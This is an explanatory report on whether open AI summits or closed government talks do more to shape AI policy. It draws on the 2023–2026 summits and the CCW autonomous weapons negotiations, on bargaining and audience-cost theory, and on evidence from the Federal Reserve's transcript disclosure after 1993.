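# Open AI forums and closed government negotiations compared

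## What counts as an open forum and a closed negotiation

Governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another in two main settings. One is the conference or summit, which companies, scientists and civil society groups attend alongside ministers, and where much of what people say becomes public. The other is the private talk between officials. There were many of both in 2026. Within about six weeks that summer, the leaders of the G7 (a group of seven rich democracies) had lunch with AI executives in France, all 193 member states of the United Nations met in Geneva, and China prepared a conference in Shanghai for more than 1,400 guests (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In September the United States and China agreed to start a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and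 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

People disagree about whether open forums or closed negotiations do more to change what governments and companies do. They disagree partly because "open" can mean that outsiders may attend, that the public may read the drafts, or only that there is a press conference at the end.

### Four questions about a meeting

An *open forum* is an international meeting on AI that admits participants other than governments and publishes much of what they say, though parts of it may be closed. A *closed negotiation* consists of talks between government officials who keep their sessions and drafts private, though they may publish the result. The distinction depends on who may attend and what the organisers publish, not on whether states negotiate a text or whether the result binds them.

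Meetings vary in how open they are to participants other than governments. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which the UN General Assembly set up, invites every government along with companies, academics, technical bodies and civil society, a mix diplomats call multistakeholder. The UN's new mechanism on cybersecurity is more restrictive. According to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*, organisations that already hold consultative status with the UN can get accreditation for the main sessions, but others can attend only if no state objects. A meeting described as "open to stakeholders" can therefore still let any government veto some of them.

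Open forums and closed negotiations also differ in how much they publish. The Global Dialogue's organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions and put them online. After a closed meeting, the public may get only a *readout*, a government's own account of what happened, and the other side may issue a different one.

Some meetings are held only to exchange views. At others, delegates negotiate a text word by word. That text may be a *treaty*, a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it, or a *declaration*, which governments endorse at a meeting. Declarations in AI diplomacy are nearly always non-binding, but the title alone doesn't guarantee this. The United Nations' *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* lists declarations with treaties and conventions among the names that binding instruments can have. A non-binding declaration can still help to create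 a *norm*, a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave.

Whether a meeting is open or closed does not reliably determine whether it produces nonbinding statements or binding law. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference of July 2026, which also advertised over 300 product launches. Two governments, meanwhile, can talk in private for years without signing anything.

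Meetings can also be official, with delegates speaking for their states, or unofficial, with people speaking for themselves. Either type can be open or closed, which gives four kinds of meeting.

| | Official | Unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI |
| **Closed** | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Forum for Cooperation on AI |

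Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the scientists' conference in the top right as a smaller gathering without national prestige at stake. It draws researchers from many countries, including China. The Forum for Cooperation on AI is a discussion series in which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, takes part. It follows the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings published a long summary of the July 2026 session without attributing any remarks, so much of the content becomes public even in this cell. *Track II dialogues* belong in the same cell. They are meetings of experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments and who usually meet in private.

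### Two meetings that fit badly

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was about as open as a meeting can be in terms of attendance. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and expo. Later that week, heads of state and chief executives attended closed high-level events. The summit counts as an open forum overall, but its openness can be credited only with results that came from the open sessions, and a large crowd at the expo does not make a leaders' text one of those results.

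The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 was a mixed case. It was a meeting of governments, but France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders. This gave access to companies but not to the public, a distinction that is easy to miss because admitting either counts as "including stakeholders".

Formal UN talks with observers are harder to classify. The main example is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its meetings are open to states that have joined or signed it. Other states, international bodies and non-governmental organisations may take part as observers, according to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents*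 page. The UN broadcasts sessions on the web. In these respects, the talks resemble an open forum with limited participation.

Observers' participation, however, depends on a *consensus rule*, under which states adopt something only if none of them objects. In November 2023 Russia objected to letting observers speak in formal sessions. At least 22 delegations defended the usual practice, but Russia did not yield, and states held the whole meeting in "informal mode". Varella and Acheson (2023) write in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that observers had to leave when states turned to the draft report, and that delegates settled the future of the autonomous weapons talks behind closed doors, partly after hours. A year later Russia offered terms, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, under which non-governmental bodies could sit in official plenaries, submit papers and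 make one informal statement each, after states had finished with every substantive item and "only in a nonpoliticized manner".

The dispute returned in November 2026. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) traces it to Russian anger at the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The EU is an outsider in these talks even though each of its 27 member states is an insider.

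The four questions therefore make more sense when applied to each session of a mixed meeting than to the whole event. The CCW, for example, is fairly open while delegates read out their positions but often closed when they decide on the wording.

### How governments make an international text

The CCW talks also show the usual path of a text, and how much outsiders can see of it.

It begins with a *mandate*, the instruction that fixes what a group of officials may write. CCW states decide at their annual meeting, or at a review conference held every five years, whether their expert group may negotiate a new protocol or only study a problem. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group's task in 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open even whether the instrument would be a treaty. Outsiders can lobby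 governments before the mandate is set, but they could not watch states agree on that wording in 2023.

The chair then circulates a *draft*. Outsiders have their best chance to influence the text at this stage, because they can read it in time to propose other wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions of the chair's "rolling text" from between November 2024 and September 2025. In January 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took observers through his latest changes in an online consultation, which Acheson (2026) covered in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

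The next step is *disputed wording*. Diplomats put square brackets around words that some state has not accepted, and then trade over them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows one such trade, over a proposal to "negotiate" a legally binding "protocol", through the last two days of the November 2026 review conference. By Thursday evening the proposal's operative parts were all in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday delegates worked from a screen in a closed-door meeting. The text on the screen changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" between about two and half past three on Saturday morning. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and part of the account rests on what delegates murmured in the corridors, including the report that Russia's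 head of delegation lacked instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Corridor talk is often the only source outsiders have for this step.

South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines *adoption* as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone. The process for a declaration ends at roughly this stage, when governments endorse it.

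The next step is *signature*. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not establish consent to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing expresses a willingness to continue, entitles the state to ratify, and obliges it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. A state consents through *ratification*, in many countries after a vote in parliament, and a treaty usually takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it. Because parliaments mostly debate in public, companies, campaigners and journalists regain at this stage the access they lost during the bracket stage, but the text is already fixed, so they can usually affect only whether their country joins.

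### The main meetings, November 2023 to December 2026

The dates of the Bletchley Park and Seoul AI summits come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the date of the Paris summit from *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, and the dates of the New Delhi summit from the Future of Life Institute. Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) lists the sessions on autonomous weapons. The sources for the two meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi are CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Tanner and colleagues give the dates of the events of summer 2026.

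| Date | Meeting | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Open forum |
| 14 May 2024 | US–China talks on AI, Geneva | Closed |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Open forum |
| 5 Sept 2024 | Council of Europe's AI treaty opens for signature, Vilnius | Treaty signing |
| 9–10 Sept 2024 | Summit on military AI, Seoul | Open forum |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Closed |
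| 10–11 Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Open forum |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Open forum |
| Feb 2026 | Summit on military AI, A Coruña | Open forum |
| 16–20 Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Open forum, closed leaders' events |
| 2–6 March 2026 | CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Mixed |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian | Closed, with a lunch for executives |
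| 25–26 June 2026 | Pax Silica summit on AI supply chains, Washington | Mixed |
| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Open forum |
| 7–10 July 2026 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | Open forum |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Open forum |
| 31 Aug–4 Sept 2026 | CCW expert group, second session, Geneva | Mixed |
| Sept 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting; Super Intelligence Dialogue agreed | Closed |
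| 16–21 Nov 2026 | CCW review conference, Geneva | Mixed |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Closed |

### Why the two are hard to compare

Counting the agreements on such a list may not show which format works better, mainly because of the *selection problem*. Easy and hard issues may go to different kinds of meeting, so a difference in results need not come from the format.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 80% of easy issues and 20% of hard ones end in agreement, whether the talks are open or closed. If nine in ten issues taken to open forums are easy and nine in ten taken to closed talks are hard, open forums will succeed 74% of the time and closed talks 26%, even though the format has no effect. The bias could also favor closed talks, if officials tend to close negotiations only once a deal is near.

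Countries also choose which talks to join. After the autonomous weapons talks stalled, campaigners urged willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. If such a process succeeds, it will be partly because the states that objected did not take part, and only partly because the talks were more open.

Closed talks can also fail without outsiders knowing. When Russia blocked the agenda of the November 2026 review conference, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported it the same day. Two governments whose officials meet privately and reach no agreement need not tell anyone. If ten rounds of closed talks produce three deals, and the governments announce all three but only one of the seven failures, the public record contains four rounds and a success rate of 75%, while the true rate is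 30%. Unannounced successes would push the error in the opposite direction, and outsiders can't tell how many unannounced successes or failures there are.

Finally, many of those judging these meetings have a stake in the answer. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, attributes the early summits' results partly to their "unique format", and people who had organised those summits took part in a workshop that informed it. Chatham House argues that solutions will come from smaller expert or regional gatherings, and it hosts small expert gatherings itself. It also published its verdict on New Delhi on 18 February, before the leaders' sessions, so that verdict was a forecast. The fullest accounts of the CCW's closed sessions come from campaigners who want a treaty and have repeatedly seen meetings end without a mandate to negotiate one, including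 in November 2026, even though a clear majority of states had backed the idea. These writers may still be right, but their descriptions of who was in the room and which words changed are more reliable than their explanations of why a meeting succeeded or failed.

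## What theory predicts about open and closed talks

A raw count of agreements can mislead, so it helps to know beforehand what a real effect of the format would look like. Political scientists and economists have argued about such effects for decades, mostly in the context of trade deals, arms control and military crises. Some of their arguments imply that closed talks help governments agree, while others imply that publicity makes governments keep their word, and both can be true of the same deal.

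### Concessions behind closed doors

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A negotiator sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with the legislators, ministries, lobbies and party colleagues whose support any deal will need. Putnam calls that support "ratification", a term he uses for informal acceptance as well as formal votes. It includes a vote in the US Senate and trade unions' willingness to tolerate an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund.

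The key concept is the *win-set*, the set of all deals that would get enough support at home if people could only accept or reject them. Governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it weakens a negotiator's position, because the other side knows the negotiator can make concessions. A small win-set gives a negotiator leverage. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty. If governments shrink their win-sets too far, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no deal.

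Publicity changes who takes part at home. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politically prominent, it often draws in groups who lose little if the talks fail, and their opposition shrinks the win-set. He gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but their talks collapsed as soon as they became public.

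The 1978 Bonn summit further illustrates the mechanism. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. A powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly acted reluctant to the end and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. This probably would not have worked on a live webcast, because West Germany's central bank, which opposed the stimulus, could have watched.

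A government that must announce a single position before the talks may also lose deals it could have won approval for at home. Putnam illustrates this by showing that a divided country can be more flexible than a united one. If 45% of a country's constituents would accept only a strict deal, 45% only a loose one, and 10% either, then 55% would prefer each deal to no deal, and the negotiator can bring home either. In a country where 90% would accept only the strict deal and 10% either, the loose deal would be rejected.

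Putnam's argument about publicity depends on new groups getting involved. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, reaches a similar result with an audience that stays the same. In his game-theoretic model, the public can't be sure that its representative shares its interests. A representative whom the public can watch has a reason to prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve the public better. That reason disappears behind closed doors. Fingleton and Raith (2001), in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, model doubts about skill instead of loyalty. They find that less able negotiators bargain more aggressively when their employers can see them, to look more capable than they are.

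However, closed talks remove a check on officials as well as the posturing. A representative who doesn't share the public's interests can give away more when the public isn't watching. In Malis and Smith's (2021) model, a foreign power offers a diplomatic visit as part of a bargain with a leader who faces a challenger at home. This trade becomes possible once the challenger cannot watch the bargaining, and it always benefits the foreign power. Other countries may lose out too. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private settlements at the World Trade Organization can let two states strike a deal at the expense of others.

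Secrecy may also only postpone domestic opposition to a deal. Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a government cannot keep a promise, as opposed to choosing to break it. American trade negotiators had this problem after the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that they had agreed to drop. A 1974 law then guaranteed a yes-or-no vote in Congress on future trade deals and set up private-sector committees to keep interest groups in touch with the negotiators. The committees gave people who could block a deal some access to the talks, but did not open them to everyone.

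### When a public promise is costly to break

If a government quietly ignores a secret deal, nobody outside can complain. In Reiter's summary, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states can make a commitment more credible by tying their own hands, so that going back on it becomes impossible or very damaging to them. Making the commitment in public is one way to do this. An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for going back on a public statement.

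*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) sets out the standard model. Two leaders in a crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down hurts a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who care little about the issue have reason to drop out early, so each side learns something about how far the other would go. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares tying hands, which hurts a leader only if they later back down, with sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It applies the idea of tying hands to commitments as well as threats, which makes it relevant to AI summits.

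*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) breaks the original theory into five premises. Backing down must cost a leader something beyond the issue itself. This cost must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to grow until war looks better than a concession. The leader must have no other means of coercing the opponent. Finally, the attempt at coercion must not make giving in more costly for the opponent.

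That last premise is doubtful for public statements. Trager argues in *A Preference for War* that leaders have less incentive to accept a settlement that looks imposed on them, so aggressive public rhetoric makes it harder for the other side to compromise. Slantchev adds in another paper that the cure "can be worse than the disease" if both leaders commit themselves so firmly that neither can retreat and war follows.

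Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think the whole mechanism is rare. They make four objections:

- Leaders usually want room for manoeuvre, so they word their threats vaguely.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier.
- Voters who care about national honour care about it whether or not the leader made an explicit threat.
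- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end may not understand the mechanism or expect it to matter.

They found hardly any clear cases in crises since 1945, and in those few the public was already hawkish. If this holds more widely, publicity at most makes it more damaging to disappoint people who already wanted a policy, rather than creating demand for it.

Defenders of the theory reply that such a search will miss most of the effect. Leaders who expect to be punished heavily for breaking a promise won't make promises they can't keep, so nobody observes the punishment. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, because leaders do sometimes back down from threats and researchers can observe what happens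 to them. Slantchev, answering a similar critique by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that leaders would have little reason to avoid clear public commitments if there were no penalty for breaking them.

Slantchev's point seems right, but it weakens the case for declarations. If governments avoid audience costs by writing vaguely, a vague declaration will produce few of those costs, however large the audience.

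The theory can also apply outside democracies. Slantchev points out that Fearon's model does not specify a type of government, and Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocratic leaders can also be punished for backing down if domestic groups dislike it and can coordinate against them. In China, the relevant audience would presumably be senior party figures more than the general public.

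It is less clear how well any of this applies to promises. Snyder and Borghard looked only at threats and took no position on promises. A retreat in a military crisis is front-page news, but few voters would notice if their government broke a promise to test AI models.

### A worked example

A small example shows how publicity can both prevent a deal and protect one. Two governments, A and B, bargain over a limit *x* from 0 to 100. A's ideal is 80 and B's is 20. Each side's loss is the distance between the limit and its ideal, or 35 if there is no deal. Assuming each side accepts a deal that is exactly as good as no deal, A will accept any limit of at least 45 and B any limit of at most 55, so they can agree on any limit from 45 to 55.

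Now suppose that A has publicly pledged not to go below 60, and that breaking the pledge adds 10 to its loss. B would lose 40 at a limit of 60, more than the 35 it would lose without a deal, so any limit B can accept requires A to break its pledge. A's total loss is then (80 − *x*) + 10, which is no more than 35 only if *x* is at least 55. B can't accept a limit above 55, so 55 is the only one left, and there both sides lose 35, the same as without a deal. Without the pledge, any limit in the original range would reduce their combined loss from 70 to 60, but breaking the pledge adds 10 and cancels that reduction.

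If B has also pledged not to go above 40, with the same penalty for breaking the pledge, B needs a limit of 45 or less while A still needs at least 55, so no limit is acceptable to both.

A more careful pledge works better for A. If A promises only not to go below 54, it can keep its word, and the possible limits narrow to between 54 and 55. A then loses 25 or 26, compared with 30 at the midpoint of 50. This is the advantage of a small win-set. But if B does the same and promises not to go above 46, there is no deal, although either pledge alone would have allowed one.

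| Public pledges (breaking one costs 10) | Limits both sides can accept |
|---|---|
| None | 45 to 55 |
| A: not below 60 | 55 only |
| A: not below 60; B: not above 40 | None |
| A: not below 54 | 54 to 55 |
| A: not below 54; B: not above 46 | None |

Once the governments have a deal, publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose they settle on 50 and one side could gain 8 by cheating. If the deal is secret, that side cheats. If the deal is public and that side would lose 10 for cheating, it would end up 2 worse off, so it keeps the deal. The governments may not even sign a secret deal. If cheating also takes 8 from the honest partner, that partner ends up losing 38, which is worse than no deal, so a government that expects this will refuse.

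In this example, the best procedure is to avoid public pledges, bargain in private and publish the result. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, most importantly that someone detects the cheating. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected loss from cheating on the public deal is 10*p*, so a party gains by cheating whenever *p* is below 80%. An 80% detection rate may be hard to reach for activity inside a company's data centre.

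The example also fixes the audience cost at 10. A leader who can blame changed circumstances might reduce it to 7, which would make cheating worthwhile again and the leader's promises less reliable. The same excuse would also make a deal easier to reach, because A could break its pledge of 60 more easily and the range from 52 to 55 would reopen.

The deal is also a one-off. In a longer relationship, a partner who notices the cheating can retaliate, and if retaliation leaves the cheater worse off by more than 8, a secret deal can hold without an audience. Finally, each side knows the other's ideal and how much the other would lose without a deal. Putnam writes that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. In such cases, a public pledge may reveal a government's real limits, or it may be a bluff.

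### What people say in front of an audience

The governments in the example have fixed preferences and only trade. In real meetings, people also try to change each other's minds. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this *arguing*, which requires claims that seem true or fair, and distinguishes it from *bargaining*, which relies on promises and credible threats.

Elster thinks an audience pushes speakers towards arguing. Few delegates will say in public that they oppose a safety rule because it would cost their companies money, so they look for a reason that could appeal to everybody. The reason may be insincere, but it still constrains them, because they will look foolish if they drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Elster calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

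He also saw the disadvantage of debating in public. He compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in public. The French setting encouraged appeals to principle, but it also encouraged grandstanding and made it harder for speakers to change their minds. Public debate may not stop the bargaining, which can move to another room, as it did at the review conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Observers who count only the public speeches will then find a lot of arguing and conclude too much from it.

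In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat asks the narrower question of whether the public should see what an official does or only how things turn out. Suppose that officials differ in ability and want to look able. Able officials have better information, which usually supports the course everyone expected. When an official's information points the other way, acting on it looks like the mistake of a less able colleague. If the public sees the action but not the result, the official may well ignore the information and do the expected thing. Letting the public see results does not create this pressure, because officials then look able by choosing well.

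Applied to AI diplomacy, Prat's result favours publishing final texts and compliance records while keeping negotiating positions private, at least for a while. But it may take years to find out whether an AI agreement worked, and many other things will have changed by then. The officials in Prat's model also have no reason to favour a lobby over the public. People who worry about lobbying have a good reason to want to see what officials do during negotiations.

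### How forums might spread norms

An open forum could matter even if nobody there makes a concession. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), argue that norms have a life cycle of three stages, and that people follow them for different reasons at each stage. First, committed campaigners try to persuade a few governments, usually through an organisation that gives them a platform. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely for the sake of their reputation. In the last stage, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit, and people stop debating it.

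Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have accepted the norm. In the spring of 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states join, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical states. For rules on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable of their time, the United States and China are the obvious examples. Without their signatures, a declaration signed by a hundred states may still be far from the tipping point.

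Forums fit the first two stages of the norm life cycle well, because they give campaigners access to governments and let governments see who else has joined. But the life cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Researchers tend to study norms that succeeded, and a norm that stalls at 20 states looks much the same at first as one that later spreads widely. A norm can also cascade without the states that matter most, as happened when major mine producers stayed out of the 1997 treaty.

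The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig argues in *The Community Trap* (2001) that public statements can bind governments that never believed them. He uses this idea, which he calls *rhetorical entrapment*, to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from central and eastern Europe even though several members expected to lose from it. Members had said for decades that their community was open to all European democracies. When the new democracies applied, supporters of enlargement quoted these statements to the reluctant members. Those members could not openly object without damaging their standing, so they gave way, although their interests had not changed.

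Entrapment requires earlier statements that are clear enough to quote, opponents willing to quote them, and a government that cares what the group thinks of it. These conditions held unusually well inside the EU. Even there, Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova (2003) argue that enlargement served the existing members' long-term interests. If so, entrapment explains less than it seems to. A government at an AI summit can also leave the group, or accept the principle and then fight over definitions.

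### Why states choose texts that do not bind them

AI summits mostly produce declarations, and *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) offers an explanation other than their format. It describes international rules along three dimensions: how strongly a rule obliges states, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to someone else. "Hard" law is high on all three, and "soft" law is weaker on at least one. A treaty with vague duties and no court can therefore be softer in practice than its legal status suggests.

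Hard law makes promises more credible and gives states a way to settle disputes about what those promises mean. But it takes longer to negotiate and limits states' freedom to decide. Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer soft law when the future is hard to predict, when the parties differ a lot, and when the loss of freedom would be large, as it often is in security matters. They expect hard law when the gains from cooperation are large and cheating is a serious danger.

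AI capabilities change quickly and governments see them as a matter of national security, which favours less binding texts, but the temptation to cheat on a limit favours more binding ones. The choice depends mainly on the issue and the states involved, so the selection problem also affects comparisons of how binding the texts are.

Supporters of declarations often present them as a first step towards a treaty, and Abbott and Snidal agree that soft law can work this way. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010) warn that when powerful states disagree about who gains from a rule, they may instead use a soft text to weaken a hard one, or take the issue to whichever body suits them.

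### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Even at forums that admit outsiders, governments will ask outsiders to leave, or move to another room, when they start trading over disputed wording.
- Governments will take principles and shared benefits to open forums. They will take concessions to a rival to closed talks, especially when a well-organised group at home would lose from them.
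- With the same states and the same issue, delegates will move further from their opening positions in closed sessions than in open ones, and will agree more often.
- Governments that make clear public pledges before the talks will reach fewer deals, particularly when both sides have made them. Vague pledges will do little harm and little good.
- States will prefer non-binding texts on uncertain, security-related issues in open and closed talks alike.
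- Governments will keep public promises more often than secret ones if others can detect violations and someone with influence cares about them. Without both conditions, the difference will be small.
- An AI norm will spread quickly only after the states that build frontier systems accept it. Governments that have endorsed a norm and later regret it will dispute its meaning or timing more often than they reject it openly.

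## Measured effects of openness in other fields

Nobody has run an experiment in which the same governments discuss the same AI issue once in public and once in private. The nearest equivalent comes from central banking, where a committee learned in 1993 that full transcripts of its meetings would eventually be made public. Evidence from the European Union, nuclear security, the G7 and internet governance is more similar to AI diplomacy but harder to interpret, because the governments involved chose how open to be.

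### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks. It meets about eight times a year, and all the members speak, but only twelve can vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later agreed to do the same for new meetings.

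This largely avoids the selection problem. The committee did not choose its easier meetings to open, and its task stayed the same. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) point out in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that the change surprised most members and was unrelated to how they conducted their debates. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

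Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode as a test. They examined whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members did so less often once they expected publication. In an earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported this decline for both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

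Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give simple counts from the same data, leaving out 1993 itself.

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Votes against the chairman | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |

Members voiced disagreement in about 15% of cases before the change and 8% after it. These figures come from an early release of economist Ellen Meade's dataset, which the St. Louis Fed (2005) hosts, and a later revision may have changed them slightly.

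Swank and his co-authors suspect that much of the debate moved to talks held before the meetings. In their model, committee members want to look competent, and disagreement makes them look less so, because able people with good information should reach the same conclusion. If the public can follow the meeting, members have a reason to settle their differences beforehand. Greenspan had predicted "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later recalled that Greenspan visited the governors separately before meetings, and then used a board meeting the day before, where the discussion was livelier than in the committee. The regional presidents did not attend these talks. Their voiced disagreements fell by 29%, compared with 71% for the governors, as one would expect if the governors had begun to argue in the earlier talks instead.

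This explanation is plausible but unproven. Meyer arrived in 1996, so he could not say from experience whether Greenspan had made the same visits before 1993. The Clinton administration appointed several new governors in these years, who may have agreed with Greenspan more than their predecessors did. Swank and colleagues address another explanation, that monetary policy had become less controversial, by noting that the committee changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one.

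To account for the change in membership, Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort speech into topics. They also separated two parts of each meeting. Members first describe the economy, mostly from prepared remarks, and then discuss what to do about interest rates, reacting to the chairman and one another.

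After the change, the meetings had more prepared speeches and less conversation. In the policy discussion, members spoke about 30% more words but asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements. They also cited 45% more numbers there, and 53% more when describing the economy.

Some of this could have other causes, because the economy changed in those years and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and his co-authors therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newcomers have more reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, while edits and economic news should affect everyone. The results below show how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993.

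| | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|
| Numbers cited when describing the economy | +48% |
| Time spent on data when describing the economy | +24% |
| Statements in the policy discussion | −34% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when describing the economy, but a narrower range when discussing policy. They seem to have prepared more and taken fewer risks. When the researchers repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost all the effects disappeared, which suggests that newcomers' behavior was not already changing in this way.

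The effect on dissent is the weakest of these results and is less well established than the loss of back-and-forth. It is small and comes from a statistical prediction based on the topics members discussed. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of voiced dissent, the gap between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

To weigh the gains against the losses, Hansen and his co-authors measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. The researchers infer that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But people can take up a topic without learning anything useful, and the researchers do not claim that monetary policy improved.

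Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to answer that question using 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Like the earlier researchers, they found that members disagreed less with the chairman after the change, especially governors. They then built a model of members who care about interest rates and about looking like experts, and used it to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity made members less accurate in booms but more accurate in recessions and overall. The main reason is that members known to favour high or low rates hid that leaning to look impartial.

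If a member's dissent mostly reflects a bias, the committee loses little when the member keeps quiet, so conformity may be less harmful than is usually assumed. However, nobody can observe the "right" interest rate directly. The model estimates it from economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations, and correctly predicts about 70% of individual members' recommendations. It is therefore much less certain that accuracy rose than that disagreement fell.

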